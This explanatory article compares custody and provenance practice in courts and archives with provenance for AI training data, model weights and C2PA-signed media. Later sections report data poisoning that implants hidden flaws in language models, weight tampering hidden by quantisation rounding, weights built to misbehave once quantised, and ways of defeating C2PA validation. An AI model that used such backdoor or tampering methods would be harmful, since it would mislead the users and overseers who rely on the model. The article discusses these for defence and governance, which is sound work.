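# Chain of custody and provenance for AI training data, model weights and generated content

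## What custody records prove in courts and archives

Chain of custody is the dated record of everyone who held an item, what they did to it and how they passed it on. Provenance is broader and covers an item's origin and history and, in archives, the circumstances in which people made a body of records. Lineage is the part of provenance that someone can trace link by link from an item back to its source or an earlier version. Police forces, courts and archives developed these ideas for physical things. Developers and lawmakers now apply them to the training data an artificial intelligence model learns from, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the text, images, sound and video it generates.

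People want to know much the same things about training data, model weights and generated content: where they came from, whether anyone has changed them, and who answers for them. A novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books, and a regulator may want to know who collected them and on what terms. A hospital that downloads model weights wants to know that they are the same ones the developer tested. A judge looking at a video of a car crash wants to know whether it came from a camera or a model. Tools for answering these questions include dataset documentation, signed weights, C2PA content credentials (signed statements attached to a media file about how it was made and edited) and watermarks (patterns hidden in the content itself). Most of these borrow from older practices whose limits lawyers and archivists know well.

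### One bag of powder

Suppose a police officer finds a bag of white powder in a suspect's pocket. She notes where and when she found it, seals it in an evidence bag, and writes her name, the date and the case number across the label. At the station she hands it to an evidence clerk. Both of them sign, and the clerk records the time and the locker. When the prosecutor wants the powder tested, a courier takes it to a laboratory, and both parties sign at each handover. The analyst checks that the seal is intact, opens the bag, records how much powder she took out, reseals the rest under her own name and sends it back. At trial the officer recognises her writing on the label, and the log shows who held the bag in the months between.

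Custody records matter more for powder than for most other evidence. A witness can recognise an unusual knife, but bags of white powder look alike, so linking one to a suspect depends almost entirely on the record.

A gap in the custody log normally affects how much weight the evidence carries, not whether it is admissible. The leading American statement on gaps is a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), a Boston cocaine case. The Court held that laboratory analysts could not just send in sworn certificates identifying the drug, because the defendant had a right to confront them in person. The dissenting justices feared that everyone who had touched a sample would now have to come to court. Justice Scalia answered for the majority that the prosecution must establish the chain of custody but need not call every handler. It chooses which steps are important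 enough to prove, and if the defendant objects, it must prove them with live witnesses. If nobody signed for an evidence bag over one weekend, the defence lawyer can tell the jury, which decides how much the gap matters. A judge would exclude the bag only if the gap were so large that no reasonable jury could find it to be the same bag.

This tolerance for gaps is consistent with the low threshold for authenticating evidence in general. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. Usually, either a witness testifies to the item's custody, or an expert examines the item and says whether it has the properties a genuine one would have, such as the right ink, handwriting or file structure.

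Cheap synthetic video makes it harder to authenticate a recording through witnesses or experts. Someone who was in the room can mistake a good fake for a real recording, and experts may not do much better. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the federal judiciary's evidence committee in October 2026 that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. This is a prediction, and the panel also included forensic researchers, but Anderson's job includes content provenance. If she is right, authentication will have to rely more on an item's history.

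The committee has a draft rule in reserve for claims that evidence was fabricated by AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), explains that the party making such a claim would first have to produce evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a witness who knows the item would not ordinarily be enough. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support the initial challenge. According to Brinsa, one of them is a gap in custody that gave someone an opportunity to tamper. The missing weekend, which is now mainly a matter for argument before the jury, could then help trigger a hearing at which the judge might exclude the evidence.

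The rule may never take effect. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, a Law360 article, describes officials as moving closer to shelving their whole AI project. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey early in 2026, fifteen said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. That number is small, but it leaves out any fakes that nobody challenged.

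### A million letters and no witnesses

An evidence log tracks one item for a few months, and the people who signed it can usually testify in court. An archivist may have to account for a million letters whose writers died a century ago, so archives rely heavily on how records are arranged.

In 1841 the French interior ministry sent its departmental archivists a circular, written by Natalis de Wailly, telling them to group documents by the body, family or person they came from. Such a group is called a *fonds*, and the principle is called *respect des fonds*. In 1881 the Prussian State Archives also required archivists to keep the papers within each group in the order their creator had kept them.

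A record makes sense through the records around it. A letter refusing a widow's pension reveals little on its own. Read with her application, the doctor's report and the forty refusals that the same clerk signed that week, it may show that nobody read her file. If a librarian moves the letter into a box marked "Pensions" with letters from six other ministries, the text survives but that evidence is lost. Luciana Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, calls the link between records of the same activity the archival bond. Duranti directs InterPARES, an international research project on keeping digital records trustworthy. Critics of the principle of keeping records from the same source together point out that several agencies may have used one set of files and that personal papers are seldom as orderly as office files. The principle remains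 the basis of archival work, and of archivists' complaint that AI developers list the sources of their data without the context.

In archival science, a record is authentic if it is what it purports to be, and the test is whether its creator made or received it, and kept and used it, in the ordinary course of business. Duranti accepts that a forgery an office relied on is therefore an authentic record of that office. For example, a forged birth certificate in a passport office's files is false about the birth, but a historian of the office would be wrong to throw it out, because it is the document the clerk had in front of her when she issued the passport.

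Archivists distinguish a record's reliability from its authenticity. A record is reliable if its contents should be believed, which depends on who made it, how much they knew, how soon they wrote it down and under what procedure. It is authentic if it is what it purports to be and is still intact. For digital records, InterPARES divides authenticity into identity (who wrote the record, to whom, when, in what matter, and in relation to which other records) and integrity (whether the record is complete and unaltered in all essential respects).

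American evidence law makes nearly the same distinction between reliability and authenticity, but in different terms. Rule 803(6), in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, admits a business record as proof of what it states if someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event, and if the business routinely made and kept such records. These conditions concern reliability, while authenticity is a separate test that is easier to meet. The committee note in the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the example of a certified spreadsheet. The certificate establishes that the output came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that the numbers are wrong.

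The committee applied this distinction to AI in its draft Rule 707, which covers AI output that a party offers without an expert. Authenticating the output would not be enough. According to Furman, the judge would also consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result. The committee has not put the current draft out for comment.

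### What three equal hashes establish

Anyone can copy a digital file perfectly, and it has no seal to break, so a hash is used instead. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit value from a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a thousand-page document flips about half of those bits. The chance that two given different files will have the same hash by accident is about one in 2^256, or one in 10^77.

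Suppose a shop's security camera records a robbery at ten on a Friday night. At nine the next morning, a detective copies the video from the recorder, computes its hash, and writes the value in her log. On Tuesday she sends the file to a laboratory, where a technician computes the hash again before doing anything else and gets the same value. Eight months later, an expert hashes the file that the jury is about to watch and gets the same value again. The jury's file is therefore, bit for bit, the one that the detective hashed on Saturday morning, so nobody trimmed it in the laboratory or swapped it on a server.

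But the shop's owner had the recorder for eleven hours. If he cut out ten minutes or replaced the whole video before the detective arrived, she hashed the altered version, and all three values still match. Later hashes can't reveal changes made before the first one. To establish what happened during those eleven hours, the court needs the owner's testimony, footage from other cameras, the recorder's internal logs, or an expert who can detect the edit.

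Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), in force since December 2017, lets a party authenticate a digital copy by its hash without calling a live witness. A qualified person instead certifies in writing that she compared the hash values of the original and the copy and found them identical. The rule was meant to reduce the cost of calling witnesses. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016) describes how, at Chelsea Manning's court-martial in 2013, the judge would admit a stored image of a WikiLeaks page only if the prosecution brought a records custodian from San Francisco to Maryland to vouch for it. The article also gives the example of a technician who copies a phone in San Diego, checks the hash and sends the copy to a colleague in Atlanta, who examines it. Before the rule, both would have had to testify. Now the first can send a certificate, unless the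 other side disputes the copying. The defendant can still raise any other objection, such as the U.S. Courts' committee note's example that someone else put the data on a hard drive.

A clerk who looks after both the file and the log can alter the file, compute a new hash and write it over the old one. A digital signature makes this change detectable, provided the clerk does not also hold the signing key. The detective computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key was used and that the signed part is unchanged. An authority can then issue a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to the detective. The court now has to trust that the authority checked the detective's identity and that the detective kept the key secret. If a thief gets the key, the authority can revoke the certificate.

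Digital signatures are also hard for archives to keep valid over time. Duranti gives the life of a certificate as five years. An archive that keeps a file for fifty years must also eventually move it to a new format, which changes the bits and breaks both the hash and the signature, even though the page looks the same to a reader. A hash that no longer matches therefore doesn't prove forgery. She advises archives to treat a digital signature like the wax seal on a letter, checking it on arrival, noting the check in the record's metadata (the descriptive data kept with it), and then removing it. After that, the reader relies on the archive instead of the signature. In her account, a judgment that a digital record is authentic is always an inference from the metadata, the system's logs and the rules about who had access.

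### Three questions for AI

Evidence rooms and archives leave three questions to put to any provenance scheme for AI.

Digital records are more easily separated from the objects they describe than an officer's label is from an evidence bag, which takes some effort to remove. Duranti notes that saving a document as a PDF copies what is visible and leaves the metadata behind. Records can also be lost when people take screenshots of images, convert weights or merge datasets, which they do every day, mostly with no wish to hide anything.

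A custody record can be intact even if its first entry was dishonest. Duranti raises this problem with blockchains, which are shared ledgers of hashes that users can add to but not delete from. Somebody could have entered a forgery at the start, and the ledger would still preserve its hash faithfully. Brinsa describes a similar problem in a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material from a confidential informant. Even a flawless custody log, beginning when the informant handed the material over, would not have shown that it was fabricated. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material.

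Readers can easily mistake a record of an account's activity for proof of who used the account. In *United States v. Browne*, prosecutors had Facebook's records of chats between several minors and an account in the name "Billy Button". The records could confirm which accounts exchanged messages and when. Prosecutors needed other evidence to show that the defendant was Billy Button: his own statement to the police, testimony from victims who had met him, and a phone at his home.

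Readers can also be too sceptical. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's guidance, which warns of the "liar's dividend", the advantage that a guilty person gains when everyone knows that fakes exist. In a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that the technology was improving but rejected an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. American procedure leaves such judgements to judges and juries. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier point out that this tacitly assumes judges and juries can tell genuine media from synthetic, or at least notice when they cannot.

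## Training data: a list of sources or an account of context?

Suppose that in 2016 a mother posts on a forum for parents of children with epilepsy. She writes that her son keeps falling asleep at school, so she has halved his evening dose. Two replies down, a pharmacist tells her to ring the clinic that day because a sudden cut can cause seizures. The forum's terms of use, which are on a separate page, forbid copying posts elsewhere.

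A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, saves a copy of the thread. The copy normally comes with its web address and the date of capture, but it identifies the author only by username. The terms of use are not saved unless the crawler also fetches that page, and even then nothing links the two files.

Developers then filter the crawl into a dataset. FineWeb, a well-known example, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). Nobody could read that much, so software strips out menus, discards pages that score badly for quality and deletes near-copies. It may keep the mother's post and drop the pharmacist's reply. If a spam site had copied the thread, the software may keep that copy and delete the original, and then the recorded address will be wrong too. Such datasets seldom record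 why a page passed, and they contain no record of the rejected pages.

Another team picks out the health questions, rewrites them as question-and-answer pairs and merges them with several hundred other collections under one licence label. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) call these collections "datasets-of-datasets" in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, and find that they often lose the original provenance information for lack of a standard structure. The web address and capture date, the last two facts left about the post, can easily disappear at this stage.

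After training, a model's weights contain no link back to the training text, but someone who has the training data can still search it for passages that resemble the model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for code. It finds the hundred most similar snippets in the training set, then ranks them by the exact fragments they share with the output. The tool needs access to the training data, and a match does not establish that the model memorised that snippet.

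### The case for a standard record

Longpre's group, the Data Provenance Initiative, traces the sources, licences and permissions of training datasets. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers, dataset creators and regulators should agree on one standard, machine-readable record that would stay with data as people merge and repackage it. A website can tell crawlers to keep out and a dataset's creator can write a description, but existing tools each cover only part of the problem and do not work together.

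The legal part of Longpre and colleagues' argument is strong. An author who sues for copyright infringement has to show that the defendant had access to the work, which is hard if nobody can say what was in the training data. Developers need the same information to follow licences, especially for datasets that people wrote specifically to train models. Longpre and colleagues think American fair use doctrine is unlikely to protect unlicensed use of these datasets.

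They also want developers to have the information before training starts, because methods for removing data from a finished model are unreliable. Developers had already trained models on LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset, before reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse led to its removal from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets.

The best-known form for describing a dataset is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues modeled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. The dataset's creator answers questions about why she made it, what it contains, how she collected and cleaned it, what people should and should not use it for, on what terms she distributes it, and who maintains it. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole. It could record that a collection includes health forums captured between 2014 and 2018 and that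 a filter removed short replies, but it would not lead anyone back to the mother's post, as a lineage record is meant to do.

Provenance also matters for safety, because someone can attack a model through its training data. In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to implant a hidden flaw in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley concludes that governments should treat data provenance as national infrastructure.

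A lineage record would help more with cleaning up such an attack than with detecting it. Once developers know that a certain website planted documents, they can use the record to find everything from that site and retrain without it. But the attacker acts before the record begins, so the planted pages would arrive with a true address, a true capture date and a hash that continues to match. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* claims that provenance frameworks may help to address poisoning, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

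Longpre and colleagues concede that disclosure may increase the chance of a lawsuit, which gives many companies a reason not to disclose. They suggest that lawmakers set minimum standards and consider legal protection for companies that do. If they are right about the incentive, a better disclosure form will not do much by itself.

### What a list of sources leaves out

Emily Maemura, who studies archived web data at the University of Illinois, thinks lineage is too narrow a goal. She is not against documentation, and *Describing Collections with Datasheets for Datasets* (Maemura and Byrne, 2023) reports on workshops that tried out datasheets on web archives. But she criticizes AI researchers for taking their idea of provenance from copyright law and from computational science, where people trace data so that others can check and reproduce a result. Archivists have argued about provenance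 for two centuries, and she draws three lessons from their arguments.

Evidence is always partial, and people's choices and politics shape what is missing. Verne Harris, writing about South Africa's state archives under apartheid, called the surviving record "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Training data are also what remains after repeated selection. A filter for toxic language, for instance, also determines whose speech a model learns from. Not every gap should be filled, since a forum may be missing because its members chose to keep crawlers out.

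Maemura also argues that records have many creators. She retells an archivist's account of a journal that a fur trader, Johann Steinbruck, kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Steinbruck wrote it, but its provenance also includes the Aboriginal practice of writing on bark, his marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal, and the editors who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. Similarly, the pharmacist and the moderators shaped the epilepsy thread, which describes the illness of a boy who wrote none of it. Most licence records have room only for a rights holder. Maemura accuses Longpre and colleagues of seeing creators mainly as copyright owners. This is a little unfair, as they also discuss communities that do not want to appear in facial recognition data, but their practical proposals do centre on permissions and licences.

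The third lesson is that a documentation standard can't replace interpretation. Somebody has to find out what a collection is, infer what its creators left unsaid and explain it. Maemura would like AI developers to train and employ "data archivists" to do this.

Training datasets are too large to read page by page. If a page averages a thousand tokens, FineWeb has about 15 billion pages, and a reader who spent one minute on each would need more than 28,000 years. Data archivists would have to work on whole websites and collections, as archivists do with a ministry's files. Some context takes little work to keep. Archivists keep records from one source together (*respect des fonds*), and a filter that similarly kept or dropped forum threads whole would preserve the pharmacist's warning without anyone reading it.

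Frances Corry, of the University of Pittsburgh, argues that archives can also learn from AI. As Pejathaya (2026) summarises her argument in *New Open-Access Article*, ideas from archival theory have already shaped datasheets, and archives could now borrow the transparency practices developed for training data to tell users the story behind a collection as well as its contents. For example, a catalogue might explain why the archivist kept some boxes and threw out others. If Corry is right, a standard form and an account of context conflict less than they seem to, because the form can include questions about context.

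Consent is harder to record than a source. A widow who gave her husband's letters to a university library in 1985 expected historians to read them, and her deed of gift does not mention training a commercial model. A complete lineage record would show that the letters came from the library, but not whether she would have agreed to this use. *Memory Without Origin* (2026), an essay on research libraries and archives, argues that institutions should set provenance conditions before training, because otherwise knowledge will circulate without traceable origins.

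### An audit of 124,278 supply chains

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues ran the largest recent test of what information stays with data as it is reused. They started with the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those that at least one user had "liked" and the models these were derived from, and looked for the datasets each one named. They then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for applications that load those models. They found 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application.

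Only 7.1% of the 1.92 million models declare any training dataset. That figure is low partly because it includes every abandoned experiment on the site. Among the roughly 152,000 models that passed the popularity filter, about 26% could be linked to an identifiable dataset, either directly or through an ancestor. The other three-quarters or so have no identifiable dataset from which to start a lineage record.

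Jewitt and colleagues then examined the chains in which everything carried one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These let anyone reuse a work provided they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Of 1,015 datasets with such a label, 96.5% lacked the licence text, including Anthropic's widely used hh-rlhf. Only 23 had both the text and a notice naming a rights holder.

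Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether models kept the notices of datasets that were themselves fully compliant. The notices were kept in 16 of 58 links between a dataset and a model (27.59%), so one more or fewer would move the rate by almost two percentage points. The corresponding figure for applications, 5.75%, is much firmer because it rests on 2,104 links. The test matched exact wording and would miss a paraphrased notice. Jewitt and colleagues also decline to extrapolate from these chains to models that declare nothing. A model without the notice has not necessarily broken the licence, since it is unsettled whether weights count as a copy of the data.

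The audit supports Longpre and colleagues on how bad things are. It also suggests that people make simple records when a platform makes them routine. Among the applications on GitHub, where a separate licence file is the convention, 74.2% had both the licence text and a copyright notice, and reaching that rate did not require hiring archivists. On Hugging Face, where people usually choose a licence label for the description page, only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both. However, Hugging Face already has a field for training datasets, and most uploaders leave it blank, which supports Maemura's point that a standard does nothing unless somebody does the work.

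A licence audit measures whether paperwork survives, but not whether the data kept its context or people consented to its use. Someone could scrape the epilepsy forum, attach the full MIT licence and add a copyright notice in his own name, and the dataset would pass even if it left out the pharmacist's reply and nobody had asked the mother. Maemura claims that the paperwork covers the wrong things, so even a score of 100% would not address her objection.

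### The EU's public summary

European law now calls for a limited record of sources. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty began on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market by the first date have until August 2027 to comply.

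The form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers use it to state who made the model and what kinds of data went into it. They then describe any public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data they used, and how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

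The summary falls well short of a custody record. It has no hashes or entries for individual items, and under the Act it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". Providers can give sizes as broad ranges, which Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises. They can also disclose less about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* notes. The template calls for large providers to list the top 10% of scraped domains by volume of content, so even a perfect summary would probably omit a small epilepsy forum.

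In January 2026, after an exhaustive search, Blankvoort and colleagues found five public summaries of training data, none from a leading developer. By 7 August, their group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions, so nobody could look up the pages. None named the specific websites it had crawled. Some statements, such as that a company "may use" a certain filter, were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had done so.

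According to the AI Accountability Lab's preliminary analysis, the count had reached 80 summaries by early December, and 46 more models appeared to lack one. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of the summaries. Seven get an A+ for usefulness, and they come from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, none of which is a large developer. Twenty-seven get D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The grades are the lab's own and reflect a strict reading of the law, but the cost of filling in a form does not easily explain the pattern. It fits the suggestion by Longpre and colleagues that companies say little about their training data because they fear being sued.

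The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that it contacted developers who had not published a summary. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover.

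A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows what a publisher can and cannot find out without such information. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the Court that the chatbot has presumably used the company's articles to answer users' questions, but that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on them. He would therefore treat the questions about training as hypothetical. The opinion does not bind the Court. With a list of the domains that Google crawled, Like Company could have checked whether its sites were among them, but not which articles got through the filters.

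## Weights and media files: can signed records be relied on?

A trained model or a photograph is a definite set of bytes when it is made, so its maker can hash and sign it that day, whereas people can go on filtering and merging a training dataset for years. Supporters of signing want the maker, and everyone who later changes the file, to sign it so that anyone can check its history. Critics of the main standard for images and video argue that checks under its current version go wrong too often for courts, newspapers or investors to rely on, though they don't object to the idea of signing.

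### Signing a model and signing a photograph

A model is usually a folder of files: the weights, often split into several pieces, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The program stores the signature in a separate file, so signing does not change the model. Before using the model, the recipient's program checks the signature, hashes its copy of the files and compares the results with the list. The check fails if any file differs.

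*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the fullest argument for signing model weights. CoSAI wants developers to sign the weights as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter them before publication, and to sign again when they publish. Anyone who trains the model further or quantises it would add a new signature. Recipients would check the files after downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them into memory.

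Suppose a hospital downloads a signed model from a public site. If the site's owner or a hacker has swapped the weights, the signature check fails, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the site. It still has to decide whose signatures to trust. A developer can also sign statements about a model, such as which data went into it or how it scored on a test. A signed statement can still be false, but the hospital will know who made it.

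NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when users upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models. But a signature made at upload, like the detective's first hash of the security video, cannot reveal changes made before then.

A valid signature does not show how the weights were trained or whether they are safe. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a developer unknowingly trained on planted documents and signed the flawed weights, every later signature check would still succeed. CoSAI also claims that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence" when a model fails. This is hard to believe, because if the fault was already in the weights when they released them, their signature helps to prove that.

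C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses much the same mechanism for media. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded it in 2021. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a Leica became the first consumer camera to support its standard in October 2023, and Adobe's software and several image generators now attach C2PA manifests.

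Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a car crash with such a camera. The camera writes a set of assertions, such as the camera model and the time the picture was taken. It hashes the image, puts the hash and the assertions into a manifest, and signs the manifest with its own key. An outside timestamp authority can add a signed statement of the time. When the photographer later crops the picture, the bytes change and the old hash no longer matches, so her editing software writes and signs a new manifest that records the crop and lists the original as an "ingredient". A reader can then open the published picture in a validator, a program that checks the hashes and signatures, and follow the history back to the camera.

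A signed record contains only what somebody entered. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal an unrecorded edit or establish that the scene was real. If two drivers staged a crash for the insurance money, a photographer's credential for the picture would be just as valid as if the crash had been an accident.

### The hospital's smaller copy

The hospital may not run the weights that the developer signed. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more than many computers can handle comfortably. Quantising it to four to five bits per weight shrinks it to about 4 gigabytes, so people often download a quantised copy, usually from someone other than the developer.

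To quantize a model, a converter divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by that scale. With a scale of 0.02, for instance, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7, which the computer later reads as 0.14. The developer's signature does not cover the converted weights because their stored bytes differ from the originals.

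The person who made the copy could sign it, but this would show only that it came from him. His signature would be equally valid if he had altered the model during the conversion. To connect the copy to the original, he has to sign a new statement that identifies the original by its hash and describes the conversion in enough detail for someone else to repeat it and get the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could do this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded collections on Hugging Face in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and found a suitable file in 198. For each file, they looked for the original weights, the version of the conversion software, the calibration data (measurements of which weights matter most) and a record of the computer, software and settings used to produce it. None of the 198 files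 had all four, and 148 lacked only that record.

The zero is less serious than it sounds, because GGUF has no field for these settings and no file could have passed based on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the written descriptions. Nineteen descriptions named the release of the conversion software, and none named the compiler, the program that turns source code into code a processor can run.

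Liu and Tsai's attempt to rebuild the files is more informative. They chose eight files from four collections by one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced one file. They then supplied two details missing from the descriptions: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and the precision used for each part of the model. With these, seven files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the usual kind in desktop computers, and five matched on an ARM processor. The file that still didn't match on x86 came from an older release of the software, and they never found the settings used to make it.

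Rounding matters because a processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps, rounding after each, or in one step, rounding only once. The answers sometimes differ in the last digit, and this occasionally makes the converter choose a different scale for a block and so store different numbers. When Liu and Tsai switched off the one-step method, four types of quantised file came out identical on both kinds of processor. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750, which is too small a change to distinguish from noise. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the software that most of these publishers use, still did not switch off the one-step method by default.

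Rounding differences can also hide tampering. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, a checker who did not know the original settings had to tolerate so much variation that about two million small, randomly placed changes could go unnoticed. None of Liu and Tsai's statistical tests detected a targeted alteration that changed the model's answer to a particular prompt.

They therefore recommend exact rebuilding. The converter would sign a manifest that includes the parent's hash, the settings and the hash of the calibration file. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log from which nobody can delete entries, and the hospital would only need to check the log. The converter would also have to publish the calibration file, because when Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly.

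Exact rebuilding has a precedent in ordinary software. Volunteers can now rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical bytes, although this took about a decade. Rebuilding converted weights would expose tampering by the converter, but not by the developer who supplied the original weights. Other researchers have shown that someone can prepare weights that behave normally until a user quantises them. If a developer did this, an honest converter would produce the malicious version, and every rebuild would match it.

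### What happened when researchers tested C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people should not yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The researchers built a mathematical model of the core protocol in version 2.2 of the specification and looked for cases where the signer and the validator end up disagreeing. They also tested widely used validators and report that vulnerabilities remain in version 2.4. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the U.S. National Security Agency.

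Golaszewski and colleagues find that C2PA meets none of five security requirements. Two are C2PA's own promises, that a validator can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to the protected part of the file. The researchers add that the signer and the validator should agree on the time of signing, different validators should reach the same verdict, and the protection should cover the whole file.

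Golaszewski and colleagues' best example is the Nikon Z6 III. Nikon added C2PA to the camera in August 2025, and the photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in one of its shooting modes that let him get the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) had reported it on 22 September. By then Horshack's pictures already failed validation if he set the software to check for revoked certificates, which it didn't do by default.

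Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adobe's validator still showed the signature as valid more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows is to ask an online service about the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could instead download a list of revoked certificates, which would reveal less about the user, but the specification forbids this.

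Dates and locations can also be changed. The researchers replaced the timestamp on one signed image, and validators displayed the false date without a warning. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photograph's location outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location on one picture, and a validator displayed the false location. Such changes could matter in a lawsuit over a car crash, where the time and place may be the only facts in dispute.

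Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. An archive that followed Duranti's advice to check the signature on arrival and record the result could still vouch for the image, but a voter who opened it in a validator would see only that it had failed.

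In fairness to C2PA, it promised only two of the five things, but the Nikon case undermines both, because anyone with a compromised key can sign a false manifest and some validators will accept it. Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. They have no complaint about the underlying cryptography. Most of what they ask for, such as compulsory checks for revoked certificates, would require new rules and better software but no new inventions.

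### Microsoft's answer: better hardware and a way back to the record

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) sets out Microsoft's view of how to make credentials more dependable. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, whose chair, Andrew Jenks, co-wrote the report. The report came out three months before the Golaszewski analysis but deals with several of the same weaknesses.

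Young and colleagues do not think that a conventional offline camera can produce a credential that deserves high confidence. They want manufacturers to use secure enclaves, isolated parts of a chip that protect the signing process from the rest of the device. Since version 2.3, C2PA has also assigned security levels to signing certificates, so validators can tell well-protected devices from weakly protected ones. Secure hardware would help against stolen keys, but Horshack did not need to steal one because the camera itself signed the pug image. To prevent this, an enclave would have to protect the whole path from the sensor to the signature.

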